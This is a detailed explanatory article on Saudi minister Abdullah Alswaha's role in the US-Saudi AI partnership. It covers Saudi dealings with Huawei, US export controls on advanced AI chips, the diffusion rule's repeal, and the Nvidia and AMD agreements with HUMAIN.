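# Abdullah Alswaha on the US-Saudi AI partnership, chip exports and China

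## 2017 to early 2025: Alswaha, Chinese suppliers and US chip controls

Abdullah Alswaha (also spelled Al-Swaha and Al-Sawaha) has been Saudi Arabia's Minister of Communications and Information Technology since April 2017. Since 2025, much of his work has been on a partnership with the United States on artificial intelligence (AI). The partnership depends on advanced American-designed chips, which Saudi companies may buy only with the US government's permission. The United States restricts these chips chiefly to keep them from China. Saudi Arabia has long bought network equipment and cloud services from Chinese companies, especially Huawei, and for years Alswaha publicly welcomed those companies. In his dealings with both countries, it has been unclear how much of that Chinese business Saudi Arabia would have to give up to get the American chips.

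Before entering government, Alswaha worked for the Saudi arm of Cisco, the American network equipment maker, which he joined in 2005 and where he became managing director in May 2016. According to an official biography, KAUST's *H.E. Abdullah Alswaha*, he was also the kingdom's chief digital officer before his appointment as minister, overseeing projects such as a national digital identity scheme. Cisco and Huawei compete for the same contracts, so nothing in his career suggests a prior attachment to Chinese equipment.

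His ministry, MCIT, oversees telecommunications infrastructure and the digital workforce. Alswaha also chairs the telecommunications regulator, the Digital Government Authority and, since 2021, the Saudi Space Agency. He does not head the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), a separate government body that publishes the kingdom's AI targets. In September 2024, SDAIA set a goal for AI to supply 12% of gross domestic product by 2030, with investment led by the Public Investment Fund, the $925 billion sovereign wealth fund, according to a CNBC story that Newsio republished as *Saudi Arabia expects to get access to Nvidia's high performance chips*. The fund also owns HUMAIN, the AI company launched in May 2025 that buys American chips. Alswaha can speak and negotiate for the government on technology, but the fund holds the money for chips, and SDAIA does not make promises on his ministry's behalf.

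### The 2019 rule for choosing suppliers

Alswaha explained his approach to suppliers in two interviews in 2019, when the United States was pressing other governments to keep Huawei out of their new 5G mobile networks. He gave the first at the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona, where the dispute overshadowed the opening day, according to Arab News' *US-China battle over Huawei comes to head at tech show* (2019). The Trump administration alleged that Beijing could use Huawei equipment to spy on internet traffic. On 26 February, the fair's second day, Alswaha told the American channel CNBC that Huawei already operated in many countries, as Nokia and Ericsson did. The kingdom was open to such companies, he said, "as long as they comply with our sovereignty, regulatory, and security requirements". Trend's *Saudi Arabia open to Huawei, says Communications Minister* (2019) reported his remarks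 via the broadcaster Al Arabiya.

Alswaha gave the Japanese agency Kyodo a fuller version in Tsukuba, at a meeting of G20 trade and digital economy ministers. Asked whether Huawei products worried him, he answered "we don't see a problem" and offered two guiding principles (Min, *Saudi technology minister open to using Huawei products*). He said the kingdom is an open economy that takes partners from the East, Europe or the West alike, and that suppliers must meet Saudi "technical, regulatory and cybersecurity requirements". The interview dates from about 9 June, the day he signed a cooperation agreement with his Japanese counterpart (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *Signing of Memorandum of Cooperation with Saudi Arabia*, 2019). His vice minister, Haytham Al-Ohali, had described the policy in much the same terms in April, when Arab News quoted him as welcoming "any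 vendor who complies".

Neither interview spelled out the requirements, so an outsider could not tell what a supplier would have to do to fail them. It is clearer who did the judging. Saudi officials decided whether a company was safe, on Saudi criteria, and an American objection to that company had no formal place in the decision. (HUMAIN later departed from this openness by promising not to buy from Huawei.)

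Alswaha also gave CNBC a reason for openness besides price, saying the kingdom would work with anyone who could help it "transfer knowledge and technology". Huawei had tailored its offer to that aim. Caixin Global's *Huawei to Build Saudi Arabia’s 5G Infrastructure* (2019) reported that on 22 February, four days before the Barcelona interview, Huawei vice president Mark Xue told an investment forum in Beijing that Saudi Arabia would start deploying the company's 5G equipment within the year. By Min's account, Xue also promised $20 million a year for three Saudi research centres and training for 10,000 Saudis. The same day, during a visit to China by Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, the Saudi ministry in charge of the Hajj pilgrimage signed a technology agreement with Huawei. But the kingdom's claim to be open to any supplier had some substance, since the Saudi operator STC used the Barcelona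 fair to sign a 5G deal with Ericsson, a Swedish company.

### Huawei's growth in the kingdom and the 2023 visit

Huawei received a Saudi investment licence before Alswaha took office. The Saudi commerce minister presented it on 31 August 2016, along with plans for an innovation centre and the training of 4,500 Saudis, according to the Saudi Ministry of Commerce's *"Huawei" Obtain a commercial license to invest in Saudi Arabia* (2016). Under Alswaha, his ministry also became a Huawei partner. In April 2022 Al-Ohali opened a national centre for new network technologies, a joint project of MCIT and King Saud University that Saudi Gazette's *Vice Minister of MCIT inaugurates National Center for Emerging Network Technologies* (2022) described as "powered by Huawei".

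Alswaha's most visible gesture towards Chinese technology was a week-long tour of Hong Kong, Shenzhen and Beijing in July 2023. In Shenzhen he met Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder and chief executive. Arab News' *Saudi minister meets Huawei CEO to expand partnership and boost digital economy* (2023), citing the Saudi Press Agency, put the meeting on Tuesday 4 July. That fits the rest of his itinerary. He was in Hong Kong on Sunday 2 July, according to Yumul and Liu's *HK, Saudi Arabia boost I&T cooperation with new deals* (2023), and the mayor of Beijing received him on the morning of 5 July. The ministry's own page, MCIT's *Alswaha Discusses Partnership to Support Growth of Regional Digital Economy* (2023), places the talks "today" but is dated 09/10/2023, which is wrong whether it means 9 October or 10 September.

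According to the ministry's summary, the talks with Ren covered digital infrastructure, modern technologies and training. The summary mentions no contract and quotes neither man. Alswaha also met Saudi students on a training programme run jointly by Huawei and the Saudi Digital Academy, an example of the knowledge transfer he had talked about in 2019.

In Beijing, Alswaha offered cooperation in "artificial intelligence, digital economy, and new infrastructure", according to *Yin Yong Meets with Minister of Communications and Information Technology* (Yang, 2023), the city government's account, which paraphrases him. *Saudi communications minister discusses expanding technology ties with China* (Arab News, 2023) reported that he also met China's industry minister, Jin Zhuanglong, to discuss a wider technology partnership. He discussed joint technology investment and Chinese access to the region's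 markets through Saudi Arabia with Zhu Jun, chairwoman of the state-backed Silk Road Fund, according to MCIT.

A release about the tour, Eye of Riyadh's *MCIT China Visit Accelerates Innovation and Technology Collaboration* (2023), placed Saudi Arabia and China at the front of "a new global, digitally driven bloc". That phrase would have been unwelcome in Washington, but it was the release's wording, not Alswaha's. His own recorded remarks were grand and vague. In Hong Kong he spoke of "an innovation bridge and a gateway for humanity", and of joining Vision 2030, the Saudi plan to diversify away from oil, to China's Belt and Road Initiative.

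Eleven companies from Hong Kong and neighbouring Chinese cities signed memoranda during the tour, among them XtalPi and Insilico Medicine, which use AI to find drugs. A Saudi-Chinese business association, founded with MCIT's support, aimed to bring 100 Chinese companies into Saudi Arabia within two years. CGTN's *Digital infrastructure continues to be a key area for Saudi-China partnership* (2023) reported Alswaha as saying that Chinese companies had already built large cloud services in the kingdom that served the whole Middle East and Africa.

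Huawei soon added another. Fierce Network's *"With Saudi, go global" Huawei launches services in Saudi Arabia* (2023) reports that the company opened a "Riyadh Region", a cluster of cloud facilities meant to serve the Middle East, Central Asia and Africa, at a summit in Riyadh. Huawei Cloud (2023) had announced the summit for 4 September. The programme included Pangu 3.0, Huawei's family of AI models. Chinese involvement in Saudi Arabia had thus moved from mobile masts to the kind of computing that American export controls were designed to restrict.

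### How the controls reached Saudi Arabia

An export licence is permission from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to ship a controlled product to a named foreign buyer. BIS, which also writes the export rules, began requiring licences for advanced AI chips going to China in October 2022. The official reasoning is that developers train advanced AI models on these chips, and that such models can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced arms and surveillance systems. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) states that China wanted such models to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies.

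That 2023 document, published seven weeks after Huawei's Riyadh launch, carried the licence requirement to the Gulf. From 17 November 2023 exporters needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to several further groups of countries, and the list in ArentFox Schiff's *Not Letting the Chips Fall Where They May* includes Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar alongside places such as Vietnam and Kazakhstan. With a list that broad, Huawei's Riyadh cloud can hardly have been the cause. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, confirmed that month that it now needed licences for some sales to the Middle East, as Fortune (2023) reported. (The CNBC story from September 2024 puts the change in May of that year, which the official text contradicts.)

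BIS required licences but adopted a presumption of approval for most of the newly covered countries, meaning that officials would grant a licence unless they found a reason not to. The presumption did not apply to any buyer that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. It therefore covered a Saudi company ordering chips for Riyadh, but not a Huawei subsidiary ordering the same chips for use there.

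Checking who owns the buyer does not prevent misuse after delivery, so American officials also had to worry about diversion and remote access. Diversion is the movement of controlled chips from an approved buyer to a prohibited one. If a Saudi company gets a licence for 1,000 chips and a middleman secretly flies 200 of them to Shenzhen, an inspector who counts the chips in the Riyadh data centre will find the gap. Remote access is the use of the chips over a network while they stay where they are. If a company in Shenzhen instead rents all 1,000 chips through a cloud account to train a model, the inspector will find none missing. To prevent that, the operator has to know who its customers are and what they run.

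### Washington's worries and the first Saudi replies

Approval proved harder to get than the presumption implied. Early in 2024 the United States curtailed shipments of Nvidia's best chips to the kingdom, according to Semafor's *US closer to green lighting Nvidia chips for Saudi Arabia* (2024). The concern was that close Saudi ties with China might let AI secrets leak there or give Chinese users access to the chips. Semafor cited no case of either. CNBC reported that China was the kingdom's largest trading partner and that its arms sales there were nearly 400% higher in 2016–2020 than in the previous five years. The Huawei projects were part of this relationship, but neither outlet tied the slowdown to a particular one.

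Reed Albergotti, who wrote the Semafor report, judged that Washington was in effect asking Saudi Arabia to cut technology ties with China in exchange for chips. If so, Alswaha's 2019 rule no longer covered the situation, because the kingdom could lose its American licences by using a supplier that met every Saudi requirement.

SDAIA gave the first public answers at its AI summit in Riyadh in September 2024. Staff there told Semafor that Saudi Arabia was working to meet American security demands. Abdulrahman Habib, a deputy chief executive at SDAIA's strategy office, told CNBC that he expected access to Nvidia's H200, then its most powerful chip, "within the next year". His forecast was based on news that the US government was considering sales, not on any licence.

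People with knowledge of Saudi policy gave Semafor a more guarded account. They said the government had taken steps, which they did not specify, to limit its dealings with Chinese companies, while keeping China as an option in case the United States refused to supply the chips. What was seen at the summit was consistent with both claims. One regular attendee noticed far fewer Chinese visitors than before, but Huawei and Alibaba both had stands. The Saudi position made sense for bargaining, since an American refusal would have pushed the kingdom towards the suppliers Washington feared. It also gave American sceptics a reason to doubt that any Saudi distance from China would last.

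Alswaha also sought ties with Americans, meeting Elon Musk in December 2024 to discuss space and AI. That one meeting is weak evidence of a move away from China.

### The AI diffusion rule

On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration replaced the country lists with a worldwide scheme. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cited concerns about not only China's army but anyone who might use a powerful model for biological weapons, cyberattacks or mass surveillance. It also said the same models could do a great deal of good if vetted organisations used them under secure conditions. The rule therefore set out to ration chips and attach conditions to them.

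It sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and its close allies had the freest access, while countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, remained shut out. Most other trading partners were in the middle tier, and Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) places Saudi Arabia there with Switzerland.

Each country in the middle tier had a cap of 790 million points of "total processing performance" for 2025 to 2027. BIS calculates this measure by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Rhodium Group converts the cap to roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Weaker chips, such as the H20, did not count toward the cap.

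There were several ways to get more:

- A buyer could order up to 1,700 H100-equivalents without a licence, and these stayed outside the cap, according to Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs*.
- An agreement between the two governments could double the volume.
- A Saudi company could apply to become a "validated end user", with an allocation of its own. In return it had to meet standards for ownership, staff, supply chain and data security, as set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Companies with a Chinese parent could not apply.
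- Companies from the top tier could seek a broader version of that status, and the chips they then installed abroad did not count against the host country.

The last provision mattered most for Saudi plans. An approved American cloud company could fill a data centre outside Riyadh without using any of the Saudi cap, while every licensed order from a Saudi company without the special status would count against it. The scheme therefore left room for plenty of American-owned computing in the kingdom. The Saudi government wanted AI capacity of its own, and its better options were to get validated status for a Saudi company or to negotiate a deal with the US government. Both gave American officials an opening to ask about Chinese suppliers.

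BIS counted chips against the caps from 1 January 2025 but gave companies until 15 May to comply. Shortly before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The 2023 licence requirement stayed in force, so Saudi buyers still needed Washington's approval for their chips.

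## May 2025: Trump's visit to Riyadh and the Nvidia and AMD agreements

In early May 2025, shortly before President Trump visited the Gulf, Semafor's *AI chips in focus ahead of Trump's visit to the Gulf* (2025) reported that his administration planned to overhaul the limits on chip sales there. Saudi Arabia's launch of HUMAIN, a company whose business ranged from data centres to Arabic-language AI models, coincided with the tour. The Middle East Institute, a Washington research organisation, thinks the timing was deliberate, because the kingdom wanted AI and data centres to anchor its relationship with the United States, which had long traded energy for security.

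Trump began the tour at the Saudi-US Investment Forum in Riyadh on Tuesday 13 May. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Lisa Su of AMD, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk joined him there, according to Goldman's *Saudi Arabia wants to build its post-oil future* (2025). The forum's programme listed Alswaha and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, as speakers (Saudi-U.S. Investment Forum, 2025). Also on 13 May, Nvidia and AMD announced agreements with HUMAIN, and in Washington BIS announced the end of the AI diffusion rule.

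### What Nvidia, AMD and HUMAIN agreed

NVIDIA (2025) announced that HUMAIN would build data centres with a capacity of up to 500 megawatts over five years, holding "several hundred thousand" of Nvidia's most advanced AI chips, or graphics processing units (GPUs). The first phase would be a supercomputer with 18,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB300 processors, or 6% of the total if the whole plan meant 300,000 processors. The whole plan was several times larger than the diffusion rule's basic cap for Saudi Arabia. HUMAIN would also run Nvidia's Omniverse software, which companies use to simulate factories and robots, and the partners would train thousands of Saudis.

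AMD and HUMAIN would together invest up to $10 billion to install 500 megawatts of computing capacity over five years, according to AMD (2025), which did not give a number of chips. HUMAIN would be responsible for the data centres, their power and the fibre links, while AMD would supply processors, networking parts and its ROCm software. The companies expected the first capacity to be running by early 2026. They described a network of computing centres "stretching from the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia to the United States", so some of the chips might have stayed in the United States.

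It is unclear how much of this was binding, because neither announcement included a contract. AMD described an "agreement" and Nvidia a "strategic partnership". Most of the large numbers were qualified with "up to" or "projected", and both companies classed their statements about the partnerships as forward-looking, the legal term for expectations that may not come true. The 18,000 GB300s were the most definite item because Nvidia named the product and an exact quantity, but it gave no price or delivery date.

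Neither company said it had a licence to export the chips. In its release, AMD warned investors that export regulations and licensing requirements could change the outcome. Nvidia's shorter list of risks did not include export rules, though it referred readers to the company's regulatory filings for other risks. The US government could still refuse, and it did not approve exports on this scale until November, but some press coverage treated the sale as settled. Fortune (2025) wrote that HUMAIN "will receive" the 18,000 chips.

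Other American companies made deals with HUMAIN that week. Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (2025) listed a memorandum of understanding with the chip designer Qualcomm and a joint investment with Amazon of more than $5 billion in a Saudi "AI zone" that would use Amazon's cloud infrastructure. Cisco, Alswaha's former employer, also signed a partnership.

Alswaha supported the deal in Nvidia's release, while Amin, HUMAIN's chief executive, spoke for the buyer. The minister thanked Nvidia and said that the collaboration "marks a turning point" and that Saudi Arabia continued to lead "as a partner of choice in shaping the future of AI". He did not mention the licences the plan depended on.

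### The repeal of the AI diffusion rule

BIS announced the repeal in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), two days before companies had to start complying with the rule. BIS objected that the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told his staff not to enforce it. BIS promised to formalize the repeal in a regulation and issue a replacement later.

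Formally repealing the AI Diffusion Rule took eighteen months. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision from Congress's audit office, noted that one version of the announcement "announced" a rescission while another only "initiated" one. It found that the rule was still legally in effect in May 2026 and that the Commerce Department had taken none of the steps needed to repeal it. The department did not formally repeal the rule until that November, in a regulation that also dealt with remote access to chips, according to Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026).

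The repeal affected Saudi buyers immediately because nobody was going to enforce the national cap. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025) advised clients that buyers still needed licences under the older rules, and Axios reported that week that new BIS guidance required Commerce Department approval for the Gulf deals. The repeal removed a published limit on Saudi purchases and left the decision with American officials, who could now settle terms country by country. Joseph Hoefer, an AI lobbyist at Monument Advocacy, told Axios that the change was a move towards "transactional, bilateral diffusion diplomacy".

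Along with the repeal, BIS warned companies about the risks of using advanced Chinese AI chips, naming Huawei's Ascend line, and about the possible consequences of letting Chinese AI models train or run on American chips. It also advised American companies on how to spot diversion. The warning about Chinese chips mattered in Saudi Arabia because Huawei had opened a cloud region there less than two years earlier.

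### Alswaha and Sacks on stage

Alswaha shared a session called "Pioneering Digital Futures" with Sacks, who made a commercial case for exporting more chips. Sacks said the most powerful companies in Silicon Valley are those that persuade the most outsiders to build on their products, and that the United States should treat its AI technology the same way. To win the AI race, he said, "we have to build the biggest partner ecosystem", and he counted Saudi Arabia among the partners (Arab News, *Saudi Arabia, US explore ways to build next generation of AI*, 2025). He compared chips to iPhones, whose worldwide spread, he said, had been good for the United States.

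On security, Sacks said that the United States did not want advanced chips to reach "countries of concern" but had never meant that policy to catch friends and allies. Maccioni, Saba and colleagues, reporting for Reuters, quoted him as saying that "[Diffusion]" was "not a risk with a friend like Saudi Arabia at all" and that there had been "a great deal of misunderstanding about the diversion of GPUs". Reuters added the bracketed word, which refers to the spread of American technology, but he may have meant diversion, since the rest of the sentence is about that. Either way, he was telling a Saudi audience that Washington had worried too much about them.

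The session appears to have no public transcript, and Alswaha's remarks are available mostly in paraphrase. According to his ministry's summary, *White House AI and Crypto Czar Highlights Saudi-US Partnership in Advancing AI* (Saudi MCIT, 2025), he said AI was central to Saudi Arabia's move to a digital economy and vital to its strategic partnership with the United States. He called that partnership a model for the world. He also said training programmes with Google, Apple and Amazon had helped produce more than 381,000 skilled Saudi digital professionals.

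Alswaha used the 381,000 figure again that day in a statement to the Saudi Press Agency, this time as the size of the kingdom's whole digital talent pool. This meaning is more plausible, because three American companies can hardly have trained all of those people, and Huawei had also run training programmes with Saudi partners. The figure covers digital work in general, so it does not show how many Saudis could run a large AI data centre.

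The same statement, in Saudi MCIT's *Communications Minister* (2025), put American investment in Saudi AI, data centres and cloud services at over $13 billion for 2024 and 2025, more than 90% of the international total. If that is right, all other foreign countries, including China, together invested less than about $1.5 billion. The ministry's account does not show Alswaha using the figure to reassure Americans worried about Chinese influence, though it could have helped. Two years earlier in China, he had praised Chinese companies for building large cloud services in the kingdom.

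Alswaha addresses American concerns more directly in Saudi Gazette's *Saudi-US strategic partnership in artificial intelligence highlighted* (2025). The newspaper reports that he acknowledged "legitimate concerns" about the misuse of advanced technology, but argued that servers with powerful processors are hard to exploit in secret. He also said the kingdom wanted to use such technology for the public good, "in cooperation with trusted partners".

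The argument about servers may not have been Alswaha's. It closely resembles Sacks's position on diversion, and the newspaper and the ministry do not always agree on who said what. The newspaper credits Alswaha with a story about AI cutting the cost of treating "cellular diseases" from $2.2 million to $100,000, while the ministry credits Sacks with an example about gene therapy for sickle cell anaemia. Both men may have talked about medicine, or a reporter may have confused them because they shared a stage.

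Even if the passage is accurate, it does not mention China or American export controls. Neither do the ministry's summary of the session, the statement to the Saudi Press Agency or Alswaha's words in Nvidia's release. He opened a second session, with Musk, by saying that relations between the two countries were moving from energy to innovation, according to Saudi MCIT's *Elon Musk in Riyadh* (2025). Sacks talked about chips reaching the wrong hands and assured the Saudis that it was not much of a problem, so Alswaha had little reason to reopen the subject.

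### Objections in Washington

Many people in Washington did not share Sacks's confidence. Axios reported that members of both parties distrusted the Gulf states because of their trade with China and feared that Chinese users would gain access to American chips through them. Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser on technology analysis to the research organisation RAND, expected the Gulf governments to keep "hedging their bets" between the two powers. Some of the doubters worked in the White House, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter critical of the deals. Much of the alarm was about the United Arab Emirates, which was reportedly negotiating for more than a million chips and had military ties with China. But critics usually spoke of "the Gulf", and Saudi Arabia had its own long history with Huawei.

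A second objection, which applied even if no Chinese company got access to the chips, was that Gulf governments could subsidise data centres so heavily that American companies might build there instead of at home. Goodrich thought American companies would probably remain the largest users of computing power in the region, but asked how much control the United States would have over machines "thousands of miles away in the desert". Just Security, a law and policy journal, quoted critics who accused the administration of outsourcing critical infrastructure "to the highest bidder".

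Sacks's comparison with the iPhone is only a partial answer to this. An iPhone sold in Riyadh extends Apple's reach without depriving the United States of anything it needs. A large data centre there also extends the reach of American technology, but it is on Saudi land, and the Saudi government can decide who uses it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign policy research organisation, accepted much of the case for exports, arguing that access to chips gave the United States leverage and that good deals could win over countries that might otherwise lean towards China. But it warned that rushed deals could hand control of a strategic technology to governments "whose interests only partially align" with American ones.

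On 15 May, two days after the forum, the chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, John Moolenaar, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, backed U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025) as cosponsors. The bill, sponsored by the Republican Bill Huizenga, would require advanced chips to be able to identify their location before export, and would require exporters to report credible information that chips had been diverted. Its supporters cited smuggling networks and front companies that were already moving American chips into China, but did not mention Saudi Arabia, according to House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Krishnamoorthi, Foster, Huizenga, Moolenaar Introduce Bill to Stop Smuggling* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 in March 2026, as The Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s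 Chip Security Act* reported.

### Diversion and remote access

Sacks's argument about diversion was reasonable, because large AI servers are difficult to move unnoticed. Evidence of smuggling elsewhere shows the problem was real, but a few big data centres under one state-backed owner are easier to check than a chain of small resellers.

The argument does not work for remote access, because every server stays in place. The Chip Security Act has much the same weakness, because a location check would correctly show that a rented chip was in Saudi Arabia. When the deals were announced, Axios said it was unclear whether there would be any restrictions on who could use the chips.

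Sacks's own government was worried about remote access. On the day he spoke, BIS (2025) published a policy statement on foreign data centres that train AI models for companies based in China. A supplier might need a licence if it knew that a data centre would use its chips to train such a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The same test applied to chips already installed abroad, and companies could not escape it by deliberately avoiding the facts. BIS also said it might put foreign companies on the Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology, for helping train such models, even if they had broken no rule.

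This gave HUMAIN a reason to be careful about Chinese customers. But the statement's test would probably not apply if, for example, a Chinese retailer rented Saudi processors to train a model that recommends clothes, because nobody would have "knowledge" of a military use. The model's developers could still gain skills and computing power that the export controls were meant to deny them.

Sacks's best reply would have been that the Gulf governments would promise to keep such customers out. He came close to this in July, when The National (2025) quoted him as saying that the Gulf partners "will honour our security agreement". Such a promise can cover remote access if it names the forbidden customers and lets someone check compliance. Neither Sacks nor Alswaha is on record as describing a promise like that in Riyadh in May. BIS did not write a general licence requirement for remote access until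 November 2026, when it began to control chips for data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

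## June to December 2025: how the US came to approve chip exports

HUMAIN left the Riyadh forum with chip agreements but without American permission to import the chips, and it waited six months for its first approval. Partway through that wait, Middle East Eye reported, citing Bloomberg, that the Commerce Department had not approved deliveries to Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates. In *Firmer Details Emerge on U.S.-Gulf AI Cooperation*, a commentary for AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, Robert Mogielnicki noted that two common explanations for the slow progress were China's role in the region and resistance inside the American bureaucracy. Some of that resistance concerned the type of buyer. According to investingLive (2025), which summarised a Wall Street Journal report, officials had security concerns about sending the best processors directly to companies linked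 to a foreign state.

More is known about the delay to the Emirati deal, and security was not the only cause. The plan was to export up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, 400,000 of them for American companies working in the Emirates. By early October the deal had stalled. Howard Lutnick, who must approve chip exports as Commerce Secretary, insisted that the Emiratis first finalise their promised investments in the United States. The delay frustrated both Huang and Sacks, as investingLive (2025) reported. There is no sign that Lutnick made the same demand of Saudi Arabia.

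### What the two governments negotiated

The fullest account of the talks is *Buying a brain*, which the Saudi-owned magazine Al Majalla published the month after the approval without naming its sources. The negotiators discussed where HUMAIN would store the chips, who would have access to them, how the company would deploy them, what network they would join and how American officials could monitor them once they were running. The Commerce Department and the National Security Council were involved for the US, and Alswaha's ministry, SDAIA and HUMAIN for Saudi Arabia. Nvidia supplied technical specifications on permitted uses. According to the magazine, the talks became more concrete after Riyadh submitted a detailed plan for operating the chips at HUMAIN's sites.

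Rules on storage mainly guard against diversion, while rules on access and networks can also address remote access. Al Majalla wrote that the agreement confined the chips to "pre-approved domains". Semafor's *Saudi set to announce slew of AI deals with US firms* (2025) had also reported that the kingdom would get a large volume of chips for some pre-approved uses. Neither outlet listed the uses, but if they also limit who the users can be, a company in Shenzhen could not simply rent the chips.

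The American side also banned Chinese equipment from the data centres. By accepting the ban, Saudi Arabia departed from Alswaha's 2019 rule that Saudi officials should judge suppliers. Al Majalla reported that Saudi Arabia was willing to adopt safeguards but "rejected any arrangements that compromised its technological sovereignty", without specifying which arrangements. The magazine said the Saudis wanted the chips to build their own Arabic models and did not want outsiders to manage them, so they may have refused to let foreigners run HUMAIN's centres. Yet the same article said that American companies manage the Gulf data centres and that operational control remains under American standards. These claims are hard to reconcile, unless the second covers only centres run by companies such as Amazon.

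The two governments also had to agree on how the approvals would work. People familiar with the talks told Bloomberg, in a story carried by The Japan Times (2025), that the United States would look favourably on export applications up to a negotiated volume. HUMAIN's suppliers would presumably still have to apply, but they would have a good idea of how many chips they could expect to ship. Semafor's sources thought the arrangement would spare the kingdom repeated requests.

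### Alswaha's October meetings

Alswaha travelled to the United States in mid-October, while HUMAIN was still waiting. His ministry's short public summaries of his meetings are the main record of the trip.

He first met two chip company executives. He and Jensen Huang discussed a partnership in "the latest AI infrastructure technologies" and the development of Saudi capabilities, according to the Saudi Ministry of Communications and Information Technology's *Minister of Communications Meets with NVIDIA CEO* (2025), dated 16 October. The next day's summary, *Minister of Communications Meets with Intel CEO* (2025), reports that he and Lip-Bu Tan discussed semiconductors and advanced computing. The ministry added that the kingdom wanted to "localize value chains" in semiconductor technologies, that is, to do some of the industry's work at home as well as buy its products.

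In Washington, the Saudi ambassador, Princess Reema bint Bandar, joined Alswaha for meetings with four officials. At the White House he met Sacks and Michael Kratsios, who heads its science and technology office. *Communications Minister Discusses with White House Officials Strengthening Saudi-U.S. Partnership in AI* (2025), dated 21 October, reported that he discussed joint innovation policies with Kratsios, and the AI partnership and ways to speed up innovation with Sacks. The ministry's account of his meeting with Lutnick, *Minister of Communications Meets with U.S. Secretary of Commerce* (2025), has the same date and lists AI, entrepreneurship and "knowledge and technology exchange" as topics. *Minister of Communications Discusses Strengthening Saudi-U.S. Partnership in Innovation and Clean Technologies* (2025), dated a day later, presented his meeting with Jacob Helberg, the Under Secretary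 of State for economic growth, energy and the environment, as largely about sustainable technology.

The five summaries do not quote Alswaha, report any decisions, or mention export licences, numbers of chips, security conditions, China or Huawei. He is unlikely to have talked only about entrepreneurship and the digital economy with the secretary who was deciding on HUMAIN's chips, and Al Majalla names his ministry among the participants in the chip talks. He probably did discuss the licences, but the public record does not connect him with any particular term of the deal or any assurance about China.

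### HUMAIN's promise about Huawei

Tareq Amin, HUMAIN's chief executive, was more direct a week later. At the Future Investment Initiative, an annual conference in Riyadh, he told Bloomberg he was confident that the United States would clear the chips because his company had given American officials detailed guarantees. One was that HUMAIN would not buy equipment from Huawei. "In our case, I will never do that," he said (Bloomberg, *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech*, 29 October 2025).

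The promise binds only HUMAIN. Amin was not speaking for the Saudi government, Alswaha's ministry, the kingdom's telecommunications operators or the Public Investment Fund's other companies. Huawei could keep running its cloud region in Riyadh, and Alswaha was free to meet the company again, as he did in 2026.

Even for HUMAIN, the promise covers only purchases from Huawei. It would still let HUMAIN buy equipment from other Chinese companies, although the ban that Al Majalla described would keep that equipment out of the data centres. The promise also does not restrict whom HUMAIN can sell to, so the company could rent American processors to a Chinese customer without breaking it. Only the licence conditions or the other guarantees, which Amin did not describe in the published part of the interview, could prevent that.

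The promise had some force, because HUMAIN would need many more American chips and US officials could refuse them if it broke its word. HUMAIN probably gave up little by making it, since the company was only five months old. G42, the Emirati AI company that was also seeking chips, had more to give up. Hawkins writes in the Bloomberg report *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain* that G42 had promised to stop buying Chinese equipment and to divest from Chinese companies. Its promise to divest from Huawei had cleared the way for a $1.5 billion partnership with Microsoft.

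TechChannel News' *US set to approve first advanced AI chip sales* reported that the head of a Saudi AI investment fund, whom it did not name, had publicly made a broader commitment, to divest from China if the United States asked. That commitment did not come from Alswaha either.

### The crown prince's visit to Washington

Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who chairs HUMAIN's board, met Trump at the White House on 18 November. Amin also went to Washington that week to help win access to the chips, according to Bloomberg's *MBS’s Pivot to AI Hinges on Trump Deal to Import US Chips* (2025). Asked in the Oval Office whether he had approved the export licences, Trump replied, "We are working on that". Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the two sides had been working on "the mechanics". Trump added that the deal would involve "certain levels of chips".

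The crown prince said that Saudi Arabia would spend about $50 billion on semiconductors in the short term and hundreds of billions in the long term. The kingdom was short of workers, he said, and needed computing power to replace some jobs and keep its economy growing. Senate Democrats' transcript of the meeting, *President Trump Holds a Bilat with Mohammed bin Salman of Saudi Arabia* (2025), records these exchanges. The crown prince also raised Saudi Arabia's pledge to invest in the United States from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion. No one involved has said that the chips depended on the larger pledge, though the timing invites comparison with Lutnick's demand on the Emiratis.

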